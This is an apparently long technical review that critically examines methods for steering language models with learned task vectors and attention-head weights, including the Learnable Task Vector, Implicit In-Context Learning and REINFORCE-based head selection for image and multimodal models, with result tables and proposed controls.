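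The function vector drops from 86.3% to 2.7% on athletes and from 69.5% to zero on sentiment, even though it involves no training on shuffled prompts. Such training could still explain the drop with learned weights, but the head outputs themselves may carry the form of the answer poorly, at least in GPT-J. Training the same weights on zero-shot prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

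CommonsenseQA shows the opposite pattern, which is harder to explain. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%. With five demonstrations, every method scores about that, including the Learnable Task Vector at 21.1%, but with no demonstrations the Learnable Task Vector reaches 41.0%. If the weights were trained on five-shot prompts, they barely helped on the kind of prompt used in training, yet accuracy was about twice chance on an unfamiliar kind. This could be a real effect of removing long, distracting demonstrations, but it needs replication.

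### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The Learnable Task Vector differs from the function vector in its choice of heads, its weights and its injection sites, and the baselines can't fully separate the effects of these differences.

The In-Context Vector gives a hint about injection sites. It also adds a different vector at every layer, without any training, and it beats the function vector on 14 of the 15 zero-shot tasks. Saglam and colleagues attribute its strength to this shared design. If they are right, part of their own method's lead over the function vector comes from using more sites and not from better weights. (The ranking of the two baselines is itself unstable, since Brumley and colleagues got the opposite order on word-level tasks.)

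The reported experiments don't include a simple control that keeps the vector at every layer and sets all the head weights to one, perhaps with a single overall strength tuned on validation data. Comparing its results with those of the trained version would show what the 448 separate weights contribute.

The comparison is also uneven because the learned weights are trained by gradient descent on the correct answers, while none of the four competing vectors is trained this way. Outperforming them is therefore good evidence that training helps, but weaker evidence that head weights are the right thing to train.

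### Regression on prompts that are too long

The regression benchmark runs the small GPT-2 models on prompts with more examples than they saw in pre-training. Each model was pre-trained for 500,000 steps on prompts of 41 examples, or 101 when the functions to be learned were neural networks. The sparse linear functions have three non-zero coefficients out of 20. The neural networks have one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

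Accuracy falls on these prompts because the untrained positional encodings keep their random initial values. The model combines a query at a late position with one of these random vectors, which its layers have not learned to process.

This way of blocking in-context learning doesn't work for every class of function. Saglam and colleagues leave out decision trees, the fourth class in the setup they follow, because untrained encodings barely affect that class. They argue that a tree maps groups of inputs to the same value, so the model depends less on matching each input to its position.

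To measure performance, they cut prompts to every length up to 101 examples (201 for the networks) and plot the squared error at each length, averaged over 256 functions. How well the head weights work depends on the prompt length used to train them:

- Training at the pre-training length, or one example beyond it, changes the error very little. The model is already accurate there, so the loss gives the weights almost nothing to correct.
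- Training at 56 examples for linear functions (1.37 times the pre-training length) or 126 for networks (1.25 times) is enough to keep the error near its best level all the way to the maximum length.
- Training on still longer prompts brings no significant further improvement.

Weights trained with a query after 56 examples also work after 101, where the random encoding is different, so they must have learned something more general than a correction for one position. Positional repair could still explain this. If all the untrained encodings are random draws of the same kind, a vector that overrides the effect of one could also override the effect of the others.

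In an abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Saglam and colleagues present the failure of existing methods beyond trained lengths as a shortcoming that their approach addresses. In the full paper, they describe long prompts only as a way to block in-context learning. The error curves fit the abstract's description at least as well as the full paper's.

The extracted baselines did much worse, despite considerable tuning. Saglam and colleagues improved the function vector by adding it at three layers instead of one, inserting dummy pairs of zeros into the prompt, and summing 35 of the model's 96 heads instead of ten. With these changes, it helped somewhat on linear functions. The In-Context Vector made predictions worse even at its best strength. The comparison omits the task vector and the State Vector because both need a separator token between input and output, which these prompts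 lack.

### Robustness to noise and skewed inputs

Two further tests change the data after the weights have been trained. In the first, Saglam and colleagues add random noise to the function values in the prompt. The function vector's error rises considerably, while the Learnable Task Vector's rises only slightly. To match its noise-free performance, the Learnable Task Vector needs training prompts of about 71 examples instead of 56. The noise is mild, however, with a variance of 1 compared with 20 for a random linear function of this kind.

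The second test draws the inputs from a skewed distribution in which the variance along the $i$-th direction is proportional to $1/i^2$, so about 63% of the variance lies along the first of the 20 directions. The Learnable Task Vector's error curves become unstable too, but its average error stays low.

Both tests support the claim that the weights are not narrowly fitted to clean training data. They don't help determine what the vector does. The demonstrations still contain most of the information about the function, so a vector that repaired the effect of position would also pass.

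### The comparison with LoRA

The Learnable Task Vector trains some parameters on prompts that the model handles badly, and the model then handles them better. To test whether ordinary fine-tuning could explain this improvement, Saglam and colleagues fine-tune the same GPT-2 models with LoRA, adding rank-8 matrices to the query, key, value and output projections of every layer. LoRA brings no notable improvement, even with the same dataset, the same 2,000 steps and prompts of the maximum length. They conclude that their method's gains come from "effective task encoding" and not from fine-tuning alone.

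The number of parameters can't explain the gain, since LoRA had 2,048 times as many parameters as the 96 head weights. But the experiment does not establish the conclusion about task encoding.

LoRA may not have had enough training. Its 2,000 steps are 0.4% of the pre-training run, and Saglam and colleagues report neither a search over learning rates nor a longer run. A small set of parameters that directly affects the last token could improve faster than a large set spread over all the projections.

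If their explanation for LoRA's failure is right, it also weakens their conclusion. They argue that LoRA relies on the positional representations the model already has, so it cannot fix encodings that pre-training did not train. The benchmark would then separate methods by how well they handle untrained positions. The Learnable Task Vector's success and LoRA's failure would therefore be little evidence of which one represents the function.

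Two other experiments would test the claim more directly. The first would train a single vector per layer and use it unchanged for every function. Such a vector cannot contain the coefficients of any particular function, so if it restored accuracy, positional repair would be enough to explain the result. The second would build a vector from head means for one linear function and add it to a prompt that demonstrates another. If the vector encodes its function, predictions should move towards that function, much as Hendel and colleagues' injected vectors changed which verb form the model produced. If predictions still followed the demonstrations, the vector would be doing something other than encoding its function.

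### Do the hidden states become more like those of a working model?

Saglam and colleagues explain the regression results by examining the last hidden state, from which the model reads off its prediction. They collect this state for 25,600 prompts of the pre-training length, where the unmodified model works best, and again for prompts of the maximum length with a vector added. They reduce each collection to its first principal component (the direction in which the states vary most), estimate the distribution of the states along it, and compare the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

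$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they become more different. In the results below, the lengths in brackets are those used to train the head weights for the linear classes and for the networks.

| Model at maximum length | Linear | Sparse linear | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.098 | 1.110 | 0.103 |
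| Function vector | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.223 |
| Learnable Task Vector (41; 101) | 1.000 | 1.056 | 0.095 |
| Learnable Task Vector (42; 102) | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.037 |
| Learnable Task Vector (56; 126) | 0.532 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
| Learnable Task Vector (71; 151) | 0.460 | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| Learnable Task Vector (86; 176) | 0.344 | 0.199 | 0.013 |
| Learnable Task Vector (101; 201) | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.038 |

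They infer that the vector works mainly by dominating the last hidden state and aligning it with that of the well-performing model. For the linear classes, the table partly agrees with the error curves. Weights trained at 41 or 42 examples barely reduce the divergence or the error, while weights trained at 56 greatly reduce both. The function vector's results also fit, since it has a lower divergence than the weights trained at 41 or 42 and helps a little with linear functions, where those weights hardly help.

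Between training lengths of 56 and 101, the divergence falls by 44% for linear functions and by 63% for sparse ones, but the error no longer improves significantly. The function vector's divergence on linear functions (0.646) is also close to that of the weights trained at length 56 (0.532), although the function vector gives a modest benefit and the weights restore nearly all the lost accuracy.

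Divergence tracks error less closely for the networks. Training on prompts of 102 and 201 examples gives almost the same divergence (0.037 and 0.038), but only the longer prompts reduce the error substantially. The function vector raises divergence from the unmodified model's 0.103 to 0.223, yet Saglam and colleagues describe it as the one baseline that does not make the model worse. Low divergence often accompanies low error in these experiments, but it does not guarantee low error or reliably rank methods.

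One reason to expect this is that the divergence compares two collections of states and ignores which state belongs to which prompt. Assigning every hidden state of the well-performing model to the wrong prompt would give a divergence of exactly zero, yet nearly every prediction would be wrong. The calculation also finds a separate principal component for each collection and removes its overall scale, so two collections could match while varying along quite different directions. Measuring the distance between the two hidden states for the same function and query would be a much stronger test of alignment.

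### Data, compute and the missing control

Training used almost 16 million prompts for each of the 15 language tasks, or close to 240 million in total. Saglam and colleagues ran everything on two workstation GPUs with 49 GB of memory each, so a small lab could do the same, but this is a very large amount of training to learn 448 weights per task.

Learning head weights may not require 10,000 samples per task. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) describes a related method that scales the outputs heads already produce and penalizes large changes. On Llama-3.2-3B, it reached about 92% accuracy on SST-2, the dataset behind the sentiment task above, with 10 training examples, and about 94% with 100. The comparison is loose because the model is newer and the method doesn't add stored averages from demonstrations.

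The language experiments also lack a freely trained vector as a control, both in the main experiments and in the appendices. Yang and colleagues' freely trained vectors also beat extracted ones, so beating extracted vectors doesn't show that training head weights works better than other forms of training. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and injection sites for both methods.

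## Learning four scalars per layer: Implicit In-context Learning

The Learnable Task Vector has a separate weight for every attention head, while *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses much coarser weights. In each layer, one scalar multiplies the average combined output of all the heads, a second multiplies the average output of the MLP, and two more multiply the model's attention and MLP outputs for the query itself. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so the method (I2CL) trains only 128 numbers. On nine classification tasks, it came within 1.3 points of ordinary few-shot prompting. It is much less clear how much of this performance comes from the demonstrations' activations and how much from retuning the model.

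### From demonstrations to a context vector

Each demonstration goes through the model separately, as a prompt with one input, its label and nothing else. At the last token, Li and colleagues record the total that layer $\ell$'s attention heads add to the residual stream, $a_\ell$, and the MLP's output, $m_\ell$. They then average over the $K$ demonstrations $(x_k, y_k)$:

$$\bar a_\ell=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_\ell(x_k,y_k),\qquad \bar m_\ell=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_\ell(x_k,y_k)$$

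"Implicit In-context Learning" calls the collection of averages the context vector, although for Llama2-7B it consists of 64 vectors with 4,096 entries each. It takes as much storage as the cached keys and values of a single demonstration token. The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the context vector, because averaging gives the same result in any order.

Running the demonstrations separately also changes what the averages capture. A function vector's components are averaged over prompts with ten demonstrations and an unanswered query, so they reflect the heads' outputs during in-context learning. The context vector instead averages over single solved examples, where the model has no earlier demonstration to learn from.

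### The update at every layer and token

At inference the prompt contains only the query. The normal update adds the attention output $a^{(i)}_\ell$ and the MLP output $m^{(i)}_\ell$ to the residual stream at token $i$. I2CL replaces each of them with a weighted mix:

$$h^{(i)}_\ell=h^{(i)}_{\ell-1}+\left(\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar a_\ell+\beta^a_\ell\,a^{(i)}_\ell\right)+\left(\lambda^m_\ell\,\bar m_\ell+\beta^m_\ell\,m^{(i)}_\ell\right)$$

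The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. The equation reduces to the unmodified model when every $\lambda$ is zero and every $\beta$ is one.

The $\lambda$ terms are steering vectors in the usual sense, since they add the same vector for every query. The $\beta$ terms scale the model's own attention and MLP outputs up or down and add nothing from the demonstrations. I2CL is therefore a hybrid vector combined with a very small form of fine-tuning.

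I2CL applies its update at every token of the query, so the last token attends to the altered states of the earlier ones. The Learnable Task Vector changes only the last token, so it cannot affect how the model processes the earlier tokens.

### Calibrating on the same demonstrations

Li and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning the strengths by hand for each task, so they train the scalars by gradient descent. Each $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and each $\beta$ at 1, which amounts to the normal model plus a tenth of the context vector. They use the demonstrations a second time as training data, minimising

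$$\mathcal L=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p\left(y_k\mid x_k;\ \bar a,\bar m,\lambda,\beta\right)$$

where each prompt contains the input $x_k$ and no demonstrations. Training takes 100 passes over the examples, or one to two minutes on a single A100 GPU. The learning rate starts at 0.01, which is 200 times the rate that Saglam and colleagues give for head weights.

Each task uses five demonstrations per class, except the 14-class DBPedia task, which uses one per class because of memory limits. A two-class task therefore has ten examples for learning 128 scalars, so overfitting is an obvious risk. Each example also contributes to the context vector with its label attached, so the averages already contain a trace of the target answer used in the loss.

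To make the scalars less sensitive to the exact activations of a few examples, Li and colleagues add random noise to the residual stream during training:

$$h\leftarrow h+\gamma\,\lVert h\rVert\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad \gamma=0.001$$

Implicit In-context Learning adds the noise twice per layer, once after the attention mix and once after the MLP mix. A standard normal vector with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, so each addition moves the stream by about 64 times $\gamma$, or 6.4% of its length. Average accuracy was 72.2% without noise and 75.1% with it. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.01 cut accuracy to 40.5%, which makes sense because each of the 64 additions would then be about 64% as long as the stream.

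### One weight per layer or one per head

The average attention output of a layer is the sum of its heads' average outputs, so the attention part of the steering vector is

$$\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar a_\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

This is a Learnable Task Vector in which all heads in a layer share one weight. Training can adjust how much each layer contributes, but within a layer it cannot favour a useful head over a useless one or use one head to cancel an unwanted part of another's output.

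Sharing a weight can greatly increase the error. In the earlier example with mean outputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ and the ideal vector $(0,1,0.5)$, separate weights missed the target by 0.5. The best shared weight is 0.2, which gives $(0.4,0.2,0)$ and misses by 1.02, compared with 1.12 for adding nothing.

The MLP averages may make up for some of this, because they can point in directions that no combination of head outputs can produce. Li and colleagues suggest giving each attention head its own scalar as a possible improvement, which would raise the number of weights on Llama2-7B's average attention outputs from 32 to 1,024. A shortage of data is not a strong reason to avoid the extra weights, since Park and colleagues trained the same number of head weights with 30 to 50 labelled examples.

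### Results on nine classification tasks

The main experiments use Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, and up to 500 test items per task. The number of possible labels is in brackets, and the scores are accuracies in %, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Task vector | I2CL | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (2) | 83.0 | 94.4 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 49.9 |
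| SST-5, film reviews (5) | 27.0 | 41.7 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 20.6 |
| MR, film reviews (2) | 73.6 | 93.2 | 82.3 | 87.7 | 50.1 |
| TREC, question type (5) | 50.0 | 77.3 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 20.1 |
| AGNews, news topic (4) | 70.2 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 27.3 |
| DBPedia, topic (14) | 72.0 | 96.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 7.3 |
| EmoC, emotion (4) | 41.8 | 75.5 | 44.6 | 63.7 | 26.8 |
| HateSpeech18 (2) | 54.2 | 70.2 | 67.7 | 69.9 | 59.8 |
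| Subj, objective or subjective (2) | 51.4 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 73.8 | 49.6 |
| **Average** | **58.13** | **76.37** | **66.16** | **75.12** | **34.61** |

These zero-shot scores are not comparable with those of Saglam and colleagues, whose unmodified GPT-J scored 0% on sentiment because it could answer with any word. Li and colleagues take the most probable of the task's labels as the answer, so chance accuracy on two-class tasks is 50%.

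On average, I2CL recovers 93% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy. That figure depends heavily on Subj, where few-shot prompting barely beats guessing and I2CL beats few-shot prompting by 21 points. Without Subj, the averages are 59.0% for zero-shot, 79.3% for few-shot and 75.3% for I2CL, so the method recovers about 80% of the gap. That is a good result for a method with no demonstrations in its prompt, but "few-shot level" overstates it, especially on emotions, where I2CL falls 12 points short of few-shot accuracy.

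I2CL beat the task vector on every task. It also beat the In-Context Vector, which averaged 64.4% even though Li and colleagues tuned its strength by hand for each task. However, like the Learnable Task Vector, I2CL is trained on the correct answers, while the vectors it was compared with are not.

Results on other models were mixed. On GPT-J, I2CL and few-shot prompting both reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for zero-shot, but I2CL was 4 points worse than the unmodified model at classifying question types. On the smaller GPT2-XL, I2CL beat few-shot prompting 61.6% to 57.2% over seven tasks. The published averages for Llama3-8B, 81.3% for few-shot and 81.2% for I2CL, are miscalculated. The nine scores average about 72.2% for each method, so the two are still tied, but about 9 points lower than published.

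### The random-noise control

Li and colleagues test whether the context vector matters by replacing it with random noise and keeping everything else the same. Accuracy falls to 34.6%, barely above the roughly 33% expected from guessing labels at random.

The control rules out the idea that any vector would work once training had tuned the scalars, at least for noise of the size tested. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the context vector, because the noise had already broken the model and left the $\beta$ scalars no real chance to help. Training could have restored the unmodified model and its 58.1% by setting every $\lambda$ to zero and every $\beta$ to one, but the result was 23 points lower, so calibration did not manage to remove the noise.

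The size of the noise may explain this failure. Li and colleagues don't report the size, but standard normal noise would have a length of about 64 in every layer. In layers where the real average is much shorter, even a tenth of the noise could overwhelm the residual stream. Random vectors with the same lengths as the real averages would be a fairer control, and the context vector of an unrelated task would be a harder one.

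### How much of the gain needs the demonstrations

The 64 $\beta$ scalars could improve accuracy even without the context vector. For example, if a few late layers make the unmodified model answer "positive" too often, training on the labelled examples alone could turn those layers down and correct the bias.

Two runs would separate the contributions. One would fix every $\lambda$ at zero and train only the $\beta$s, and the other would fix every $\beta$ at one and train only the $\lambda$s. Li and colleagues report neither, but they do compare three versions of the mixing formula. Writing $v$ for an average from the demonstrations and $a$ for the model's own output:

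| Formula | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.1% |
| $\lambda v+a$, with $\lambda>0$ | 63.6% |
| $(\lambda v+(1-\lambda)a)\,\beta$, with $\beta>0$ | 71.4% |
| $\lambda v+\beta a$, no constraints | 75.1% |

The first formula is close to the second missing run, except that it also doesn't allow negative $\lambda$. Adding demonstration vectors without any rescaling adds at least 5.5 points. The other 11.5 points could come from the $\beta$s, from negative $\lambda$s, or from the two halves working together. Li and colleagues credit both allowing subtraction and scaling independently, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

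Other results in the paper suggest that retuning matters a lot. IA3, a fine-tuning method, multiplies individual entries of the model's activations by trained factors and stores nothing from the demonstrations. Trained on the same examples, it averaged 73.0%, compared with 75.1% for I2CL. Without Subj, the two are nearly equal (75.0% and 75.3%). This shows that rescaling alone can produce a gain of this size, but it doesn't prove that 64 trained numbers would be enough, because IA3 has 262,144. The method of *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, which only scales existing head outputs, also did well on SST-2.

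Applying I2CL on top of few-shot prompting raised average accuracy over eight tasks from 75.2% to 82.0%, even though a summary of demonstrations already in the prompt should add little information. Most of the increase came from Subj, which rose from 52.6% to 89.8%, with smaller gains on hate speech and question types. The most likely explanation is that gradient descent on the labels taught the model something it had not learned from seeing them in the prompt. This explanation also fits I2CL's surprising score on Subj without demonstrations, since LoRA reached 70.5% there with the same training data.

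Tests with wrong labels support this explanation. Giving the demonstrations random labels when building the context vector made little difference, but using random labels for calibration ruined the method. The first finding is what one would expect from averaging. If an activation were simply the sum of a part $f(x)$ that depends on the input and a part $g(y)$ that depends on the label, the average would be

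$$\frac1K\sum_k f(x_k)+\frac1K\sum_k g(y_k)$$

and shuffling the labels would leave it unchanged. Only an interaction between input and label could preserve the pairing. The context vector therefore probably contains mostly the kind of text, the template and the set of possible labels, while the rule that connects inputs to labels comes from the model's existing knowledge and from calibration.

Scrambling the words of the demonstrations or removing the template clearly lowered accuracy, so the context vector does contribute something. $\beta$ may also partly imitate in-context learning, since $\beta a+\lambda v$ has the same form as Xiong and colleagues' identity for a head's output. But the factor in that identity differs between heads and queries, and nothing in the loss pushes $\beta$ towards it. The argument also doesn't apply to the MLP scalars.

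Woo and colleagues ran a cleaner ablation on their own method, which replaces $\beta$ with a full matrix and $\lambda v$ with a fitted constant vector. On Llama-3.2-3B, the unmodified model averaged 73.5% over 12 tasks. The constant vector alone gave 72.8%, the matrix alone 80.6%, and both together 80.7%. In that method, once the matrix transformed the model's own activations, adding a fixed steering vector at every layer made almost no difference. The result doesn't transfer directly to I2CL, because a full matrix fitted to the effects of demonstrations can store much more about them than a scalar can.

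### Modules, layers and tokens

The remaining ablations change where I2CL acts. Using only the attention outputs gave 67.0%, and using only the MLP outputs gave 70.3%. This counts somewhat against building vectors from attention heads alone, although an MLP average also reflects what the heads have brought to the last token. Mixing in the complete hidden state at each layer gave 56.8%, slightly worse than the unmodified model. Li and colleagues suggest that this makes the scalars harder to train because hidden states accumulate over the layers.

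Restricting the method to the first third of the layers gave 58.2%, almost exactly the zero-shot score. The middle and last thirds gave 64.1% and 64.0%, still well below the 75.1% for all layers.

Changing only the last token gave 66.8%, close to the task vector's 66.2%, so much of I2CL's lead over the task vector may come from changing every token rather than from better weights. Changing only the first token still gave 62.1%, even though that token comes before the query and cannot depend on it. The change must reach the later tokens through attention.

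Each of these restrictions removes both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ scalars. For example, the advantage of MLPs over attention could mean that MLP averages make better steering vectors or that MLP outputs are more useful to rescale.

### New demonstrations and sensitivity to the old ones

Li and colleagues tested whether calibration must be repeated for each new set of demonstrations. They kept the trained scalars and built new context vectors from five unseen groups of examples, and accuracy held up well. The clearest result came from an artificial task in which the model must label random strings "A", random special characters "B" and random numbers "C". Few-shot prompting scored 66.2%, I2CL 86.5%, and I2CL with unseen demonstrations 86.4%.

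This removes the worry that the scalars rely on traces of the training answers in the context vector. It is weaker evidence that the scalars could work with very different vectors, because context vectors from the same task are similar. In a two-dimensional plot, context vectors from different groups of demonstrations cluster tightly by task.

Li and colleagues also claim that I2CL is more robust than few-shot prompting to a bad choice of demonstrations. They sampled 20 groups of demonstrations, picked the one that did worst in few-shot prompts on held-out data, and used it for both methods. Few-shot accuracy fell by 7% and I2CL's by 0.5%. This comparison favors I2CL, because they picked the group for doing badly in few-shot prompts. It shows that demonstrations that are bad for few-shot prompting need not be bad for I2CL, but other groups may be. The main results suggest that some are, since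 the standard deviation across the five seeds averages 3.0 points for I2CL and 2.6 for few-shot prompting.

### The scalars as task identifiers

Joining all the calibrated scalars for a task gives a list of 128 numbers. Li and colleagues computed this list several times per task with different random seeds and plotted the results in two dimensions. Lists for the same task form tight clusters, and the clusters for different tasks are separate, except that SST-2 and MR overlap. Both of these datasets consist of film reviews from the same website. Li and colleagues conclude that the scalars can serve as "task-ids".

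"Implicit In-context Learning" also tests transfer by applying one task's scalars and context vector to another task. SST-2 and MR helped each other, and SST-5 helped both. Other transfers hurt performance, and for some pairs of tasks, transfer worked in only one direction. Because the scalars and context vector were moved together, these results cannot show that the scalars alone represent the task. Testing that would require pairing one task's scalars with another's context vector.

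Their transfer algorithm goes further:

1. Calibrate the new task as usual.
2. Find earlier tasks whose scalars have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the new ones.
3. Average the scalars and context vectors of those tasks, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
4. Calibrate again from this average, using the averaged context vector.

Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.2% on SST-5 and from 87.7% to 90.0% on MR, the only tasks with more than one similar neighbour. Both gains are less than twice the standard deviation across seeds, so they are promising but far from certain.

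Cosine similarity is a questionable measure here because every task starts from the same values, so all pairs have a similarity of exactly 1 before training. If the scalars of two unrelated tasks then moved independently by about 0.3 each, their similarity would still be about 0.85, above the threshold. Most pairs must have moved further than this, since few tasks had several neighbours. Even so, subtracting the initial values first would limit the comparison to what calibration had learned.

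The clusters show that calibration is repeatable, since different demonstrations of a task lead to similar scalars. The scalars can therefore identify a task without describing it. Their values are hard to interpret. They fluctuate from layer to layer, and some are negative, so the method subtracts the context vector in some layers and adds it in others.

### Tests on newer models

Woo and colleagues retested I2CL on five more recent models and 12 classification tasks. The last column gives the share of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy that I2CL closes.

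| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL | Park and colleagues' head weights | Gap recovered by I2CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61.0% | 68.5% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.7% | 80.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5% | 78.6% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.0% | 82.8% | 77.2% | 79.9% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 9% |

None of these comes close to the original 93%. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Five of the 12 tasks also appear in the original paper, and on those I2CL recovers 70% of the gap for Llama-3.2-3B but only 24% for Gemma-2-27B. On the other seven, which include multiple-choice questions, paraphrase detection and claim checking, I2CL lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.2% to 73.6%, while few-shot prompting left it almost unchanged. Some setting of the scalars reproduces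 the unmodified model, so calibration must have overfitted its few examples.

Park and colleagues tested I2CL on Llama-3.1-8B with a wider range of tasks, again with mixed results. It did better than ten-shot prompting on the 57 function-vector tasks (79.9% vs. 76.8%) and on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (50.6% vs. 47.2%). It did worse on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another (28.0% vs. 44.0%), and on the expert-level questions of MMLU-Pro (27.1% vs. 36.5%). Their own method of weighting heads beat both I2CL and ten-shot prompting on all four benchmarks.

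Head weights also outperform I2CL on all five models in the table above. This is the best available evidence that weighting heads separately is worth the extra parameters, but the comparison isn't controlled because the two methods differ in other ways. Park and colleagues' method doesn't modify the MLPs, acts only on the last token, takes its averages from ten-shot prompts and keeps its weights between zero and one. Giving I2CL separate head weights and changing nothing else would directly test whether they help.

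I2CL saves computing time only when there are enough queries to make up for the work it does before the first one. In Park and colleagues' runs on news topics, I2CL took 29.9 minutes for 1,000 queries, while ten-shot prompting took 24.8. For 10,000 queries, I2CL took 178.7 minutes and ten-shot prompting took 248.4. These figures put the break-even point at roughly 1,600 queries.

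## Learning which attention heads to use

Todd and colleagues chose the function vector's heads by ranking them individually. A search can instead learn which heads to use by trying many sets, measuring how well the model answers with each, and shifting towards the sets that work. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) did this for an image model. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) then did it for models that read both images and text.

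Both methods replace a head's own output with its mean over the demonstrations. This is Park and colleagues' mixing formula with each weight $w_{\ell j}$ restricted to zero or one. A selected head gives the same output for every query, so anything it would have computed from the query is lost. A function vector is instead added to the residual stream, leaving every head's own output in place. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps that approach for multimodal models, ranking heads by average indirect effect and adding the sum of their outputs.

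### From examples to a set of heads

Huang and colleagues start by running the model on prompts with four demonstrations (an image, a question and an answer each) and a query. They record every head's activation at the last token and average over 100 prompts, so the means draw on 400 demonstrations. No single prompt could hold that many. One of their models, Qwen-VL, has room for 8,192 tokens and spends 256 on each image, which limits it to 32 images even without any text. (They average the activations before the output projection. This changes nothing, because projecting the mean gives the same vector as averaging the projections.)

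Hojel and colleagues use MAE-VQGAN, an image model that fills in the blank cell of a two-by-two grid whose other cells hold an example input, the example's output and a query image. Because the model has no last token that could gather information about the task, they compute each head's mean output at every token position. They group the positions into the query image, the blank and one summary token to keep the search manageable. This leaves 1,152 decisions about whether to replace a given head's output in a given group.

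Each choice then gets a trainable number $\phi_{\ell j}$, which a sigmoid turns into a probability $\pi_{\ell j}=\sigma(\phi_{\ell j})$. One training step works like this:

1. For each head, draw a one with probability $\pi_{\ell j}$ and a zero otherwise. The ones form a set of heads.
2. Run the model on a query with known answer, replace the outputs of the heads in the set, and compute the loss.
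3. Repeat with new draws. Both papers use 32 sets for each training example.
4. Raise the probabilities of heads that appear more often in sets with a low loss, and lower the others.

The last step needs some care because gradients cannot pass through a random draw of zero or one. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from reinforcement learning, gets around this by differentiating the probability of drawing a set instead of the set itself:

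$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E\left[\mathcal L(w)\right]=\mathbb E\left[\mathcal L(w)\,\nabla_\phi\log p_\phi(w)\right]$$

For independent draws, the derivative of the log probability with respect to $\phi_{\ell j}$ is just $w_{\ell j}-\pi_{\ell j}$. With $M$ sampled sets and learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$\phi_{\ell j}\;\leftarrow\;\phi_{\ell j}-\eta\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal L\left(w^{(m)}\right)\left(w^{(m)}_{\ell j}-\pi_{\ell j}\right)$$

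Both papers use this gradient with the Adam optimizer. Huang and colleagues' printed algorithm leaves out the log-probability factor, but the gradient would be zero without it, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up. After training, a final sample from the learned probabilities determines which heads to use.

The search doesn't backpropagate through the model, but it needs many forward passes. At each of 600 steps, Hojel and colleagues test 32 sets of heads on each of ten images, or 192,000 passes for one task. Ranking GPT-J's heads took about as many for all tasks combined.

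### Two heads that only work together

Suppose there are two heads, each with $\phi=0$ and so a 0.5 probability of being drawn. The loss is 0.2 if both heads are drawn and 1.0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 1, each possible draw changes the two $\phi$ values as follows.

| Sampled set | Loss | Change to $\phi_1$ | Change to $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Head 1 only | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
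| Head 2 only | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both heads | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

On average, both numbers rise to 0.1, which raises both probabilities to about 0.525, and further steps raise them more. Ranking heads by testing each one alone would give both heads a score of zero.

The table also shows how noisy the updates are. Even drawing the best set lowers both numbers, though by less than the bad draws move them. The change from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.42, four times the average change. Averaging 32 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.075, but in a real search each loss reflects the combined effect of hundreds of heads. A common remedy is to subtract the average loss from each loss before the update. In the example, this leaves the average change at 0.1 and cuts the standard deviation for a single draw to 0.14. The formula in *Finding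 Visual Task Vectors* doesn't include this subtraction.

Joint search also has trouble with larger combinations. Hojel and colleagues start with $\phi=-1$, which selects each head with probability 0.27. A given pair then appears together in about two of the 32 sets, and a given trio in fewer than one on average. If three heads help only when used together, the search may take a long time to find them.

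### Results on images

Hojel and colleagues tested four tasks: segmenting the foreground object, brightening a dark image, colouring a greyscale one, and filling in a missing square. Segmentation scores measure the overlap with the correct mask, so higher is better. The other three columns give squared error.

| Method | Segmentation | Brightening | Colouring | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
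| Ranking by causal effect | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Greedy random search | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| Learned selection, one set per task | **0.353** | **0.458** | **0.453** | **0.480** |
| Learned selection, one set for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |

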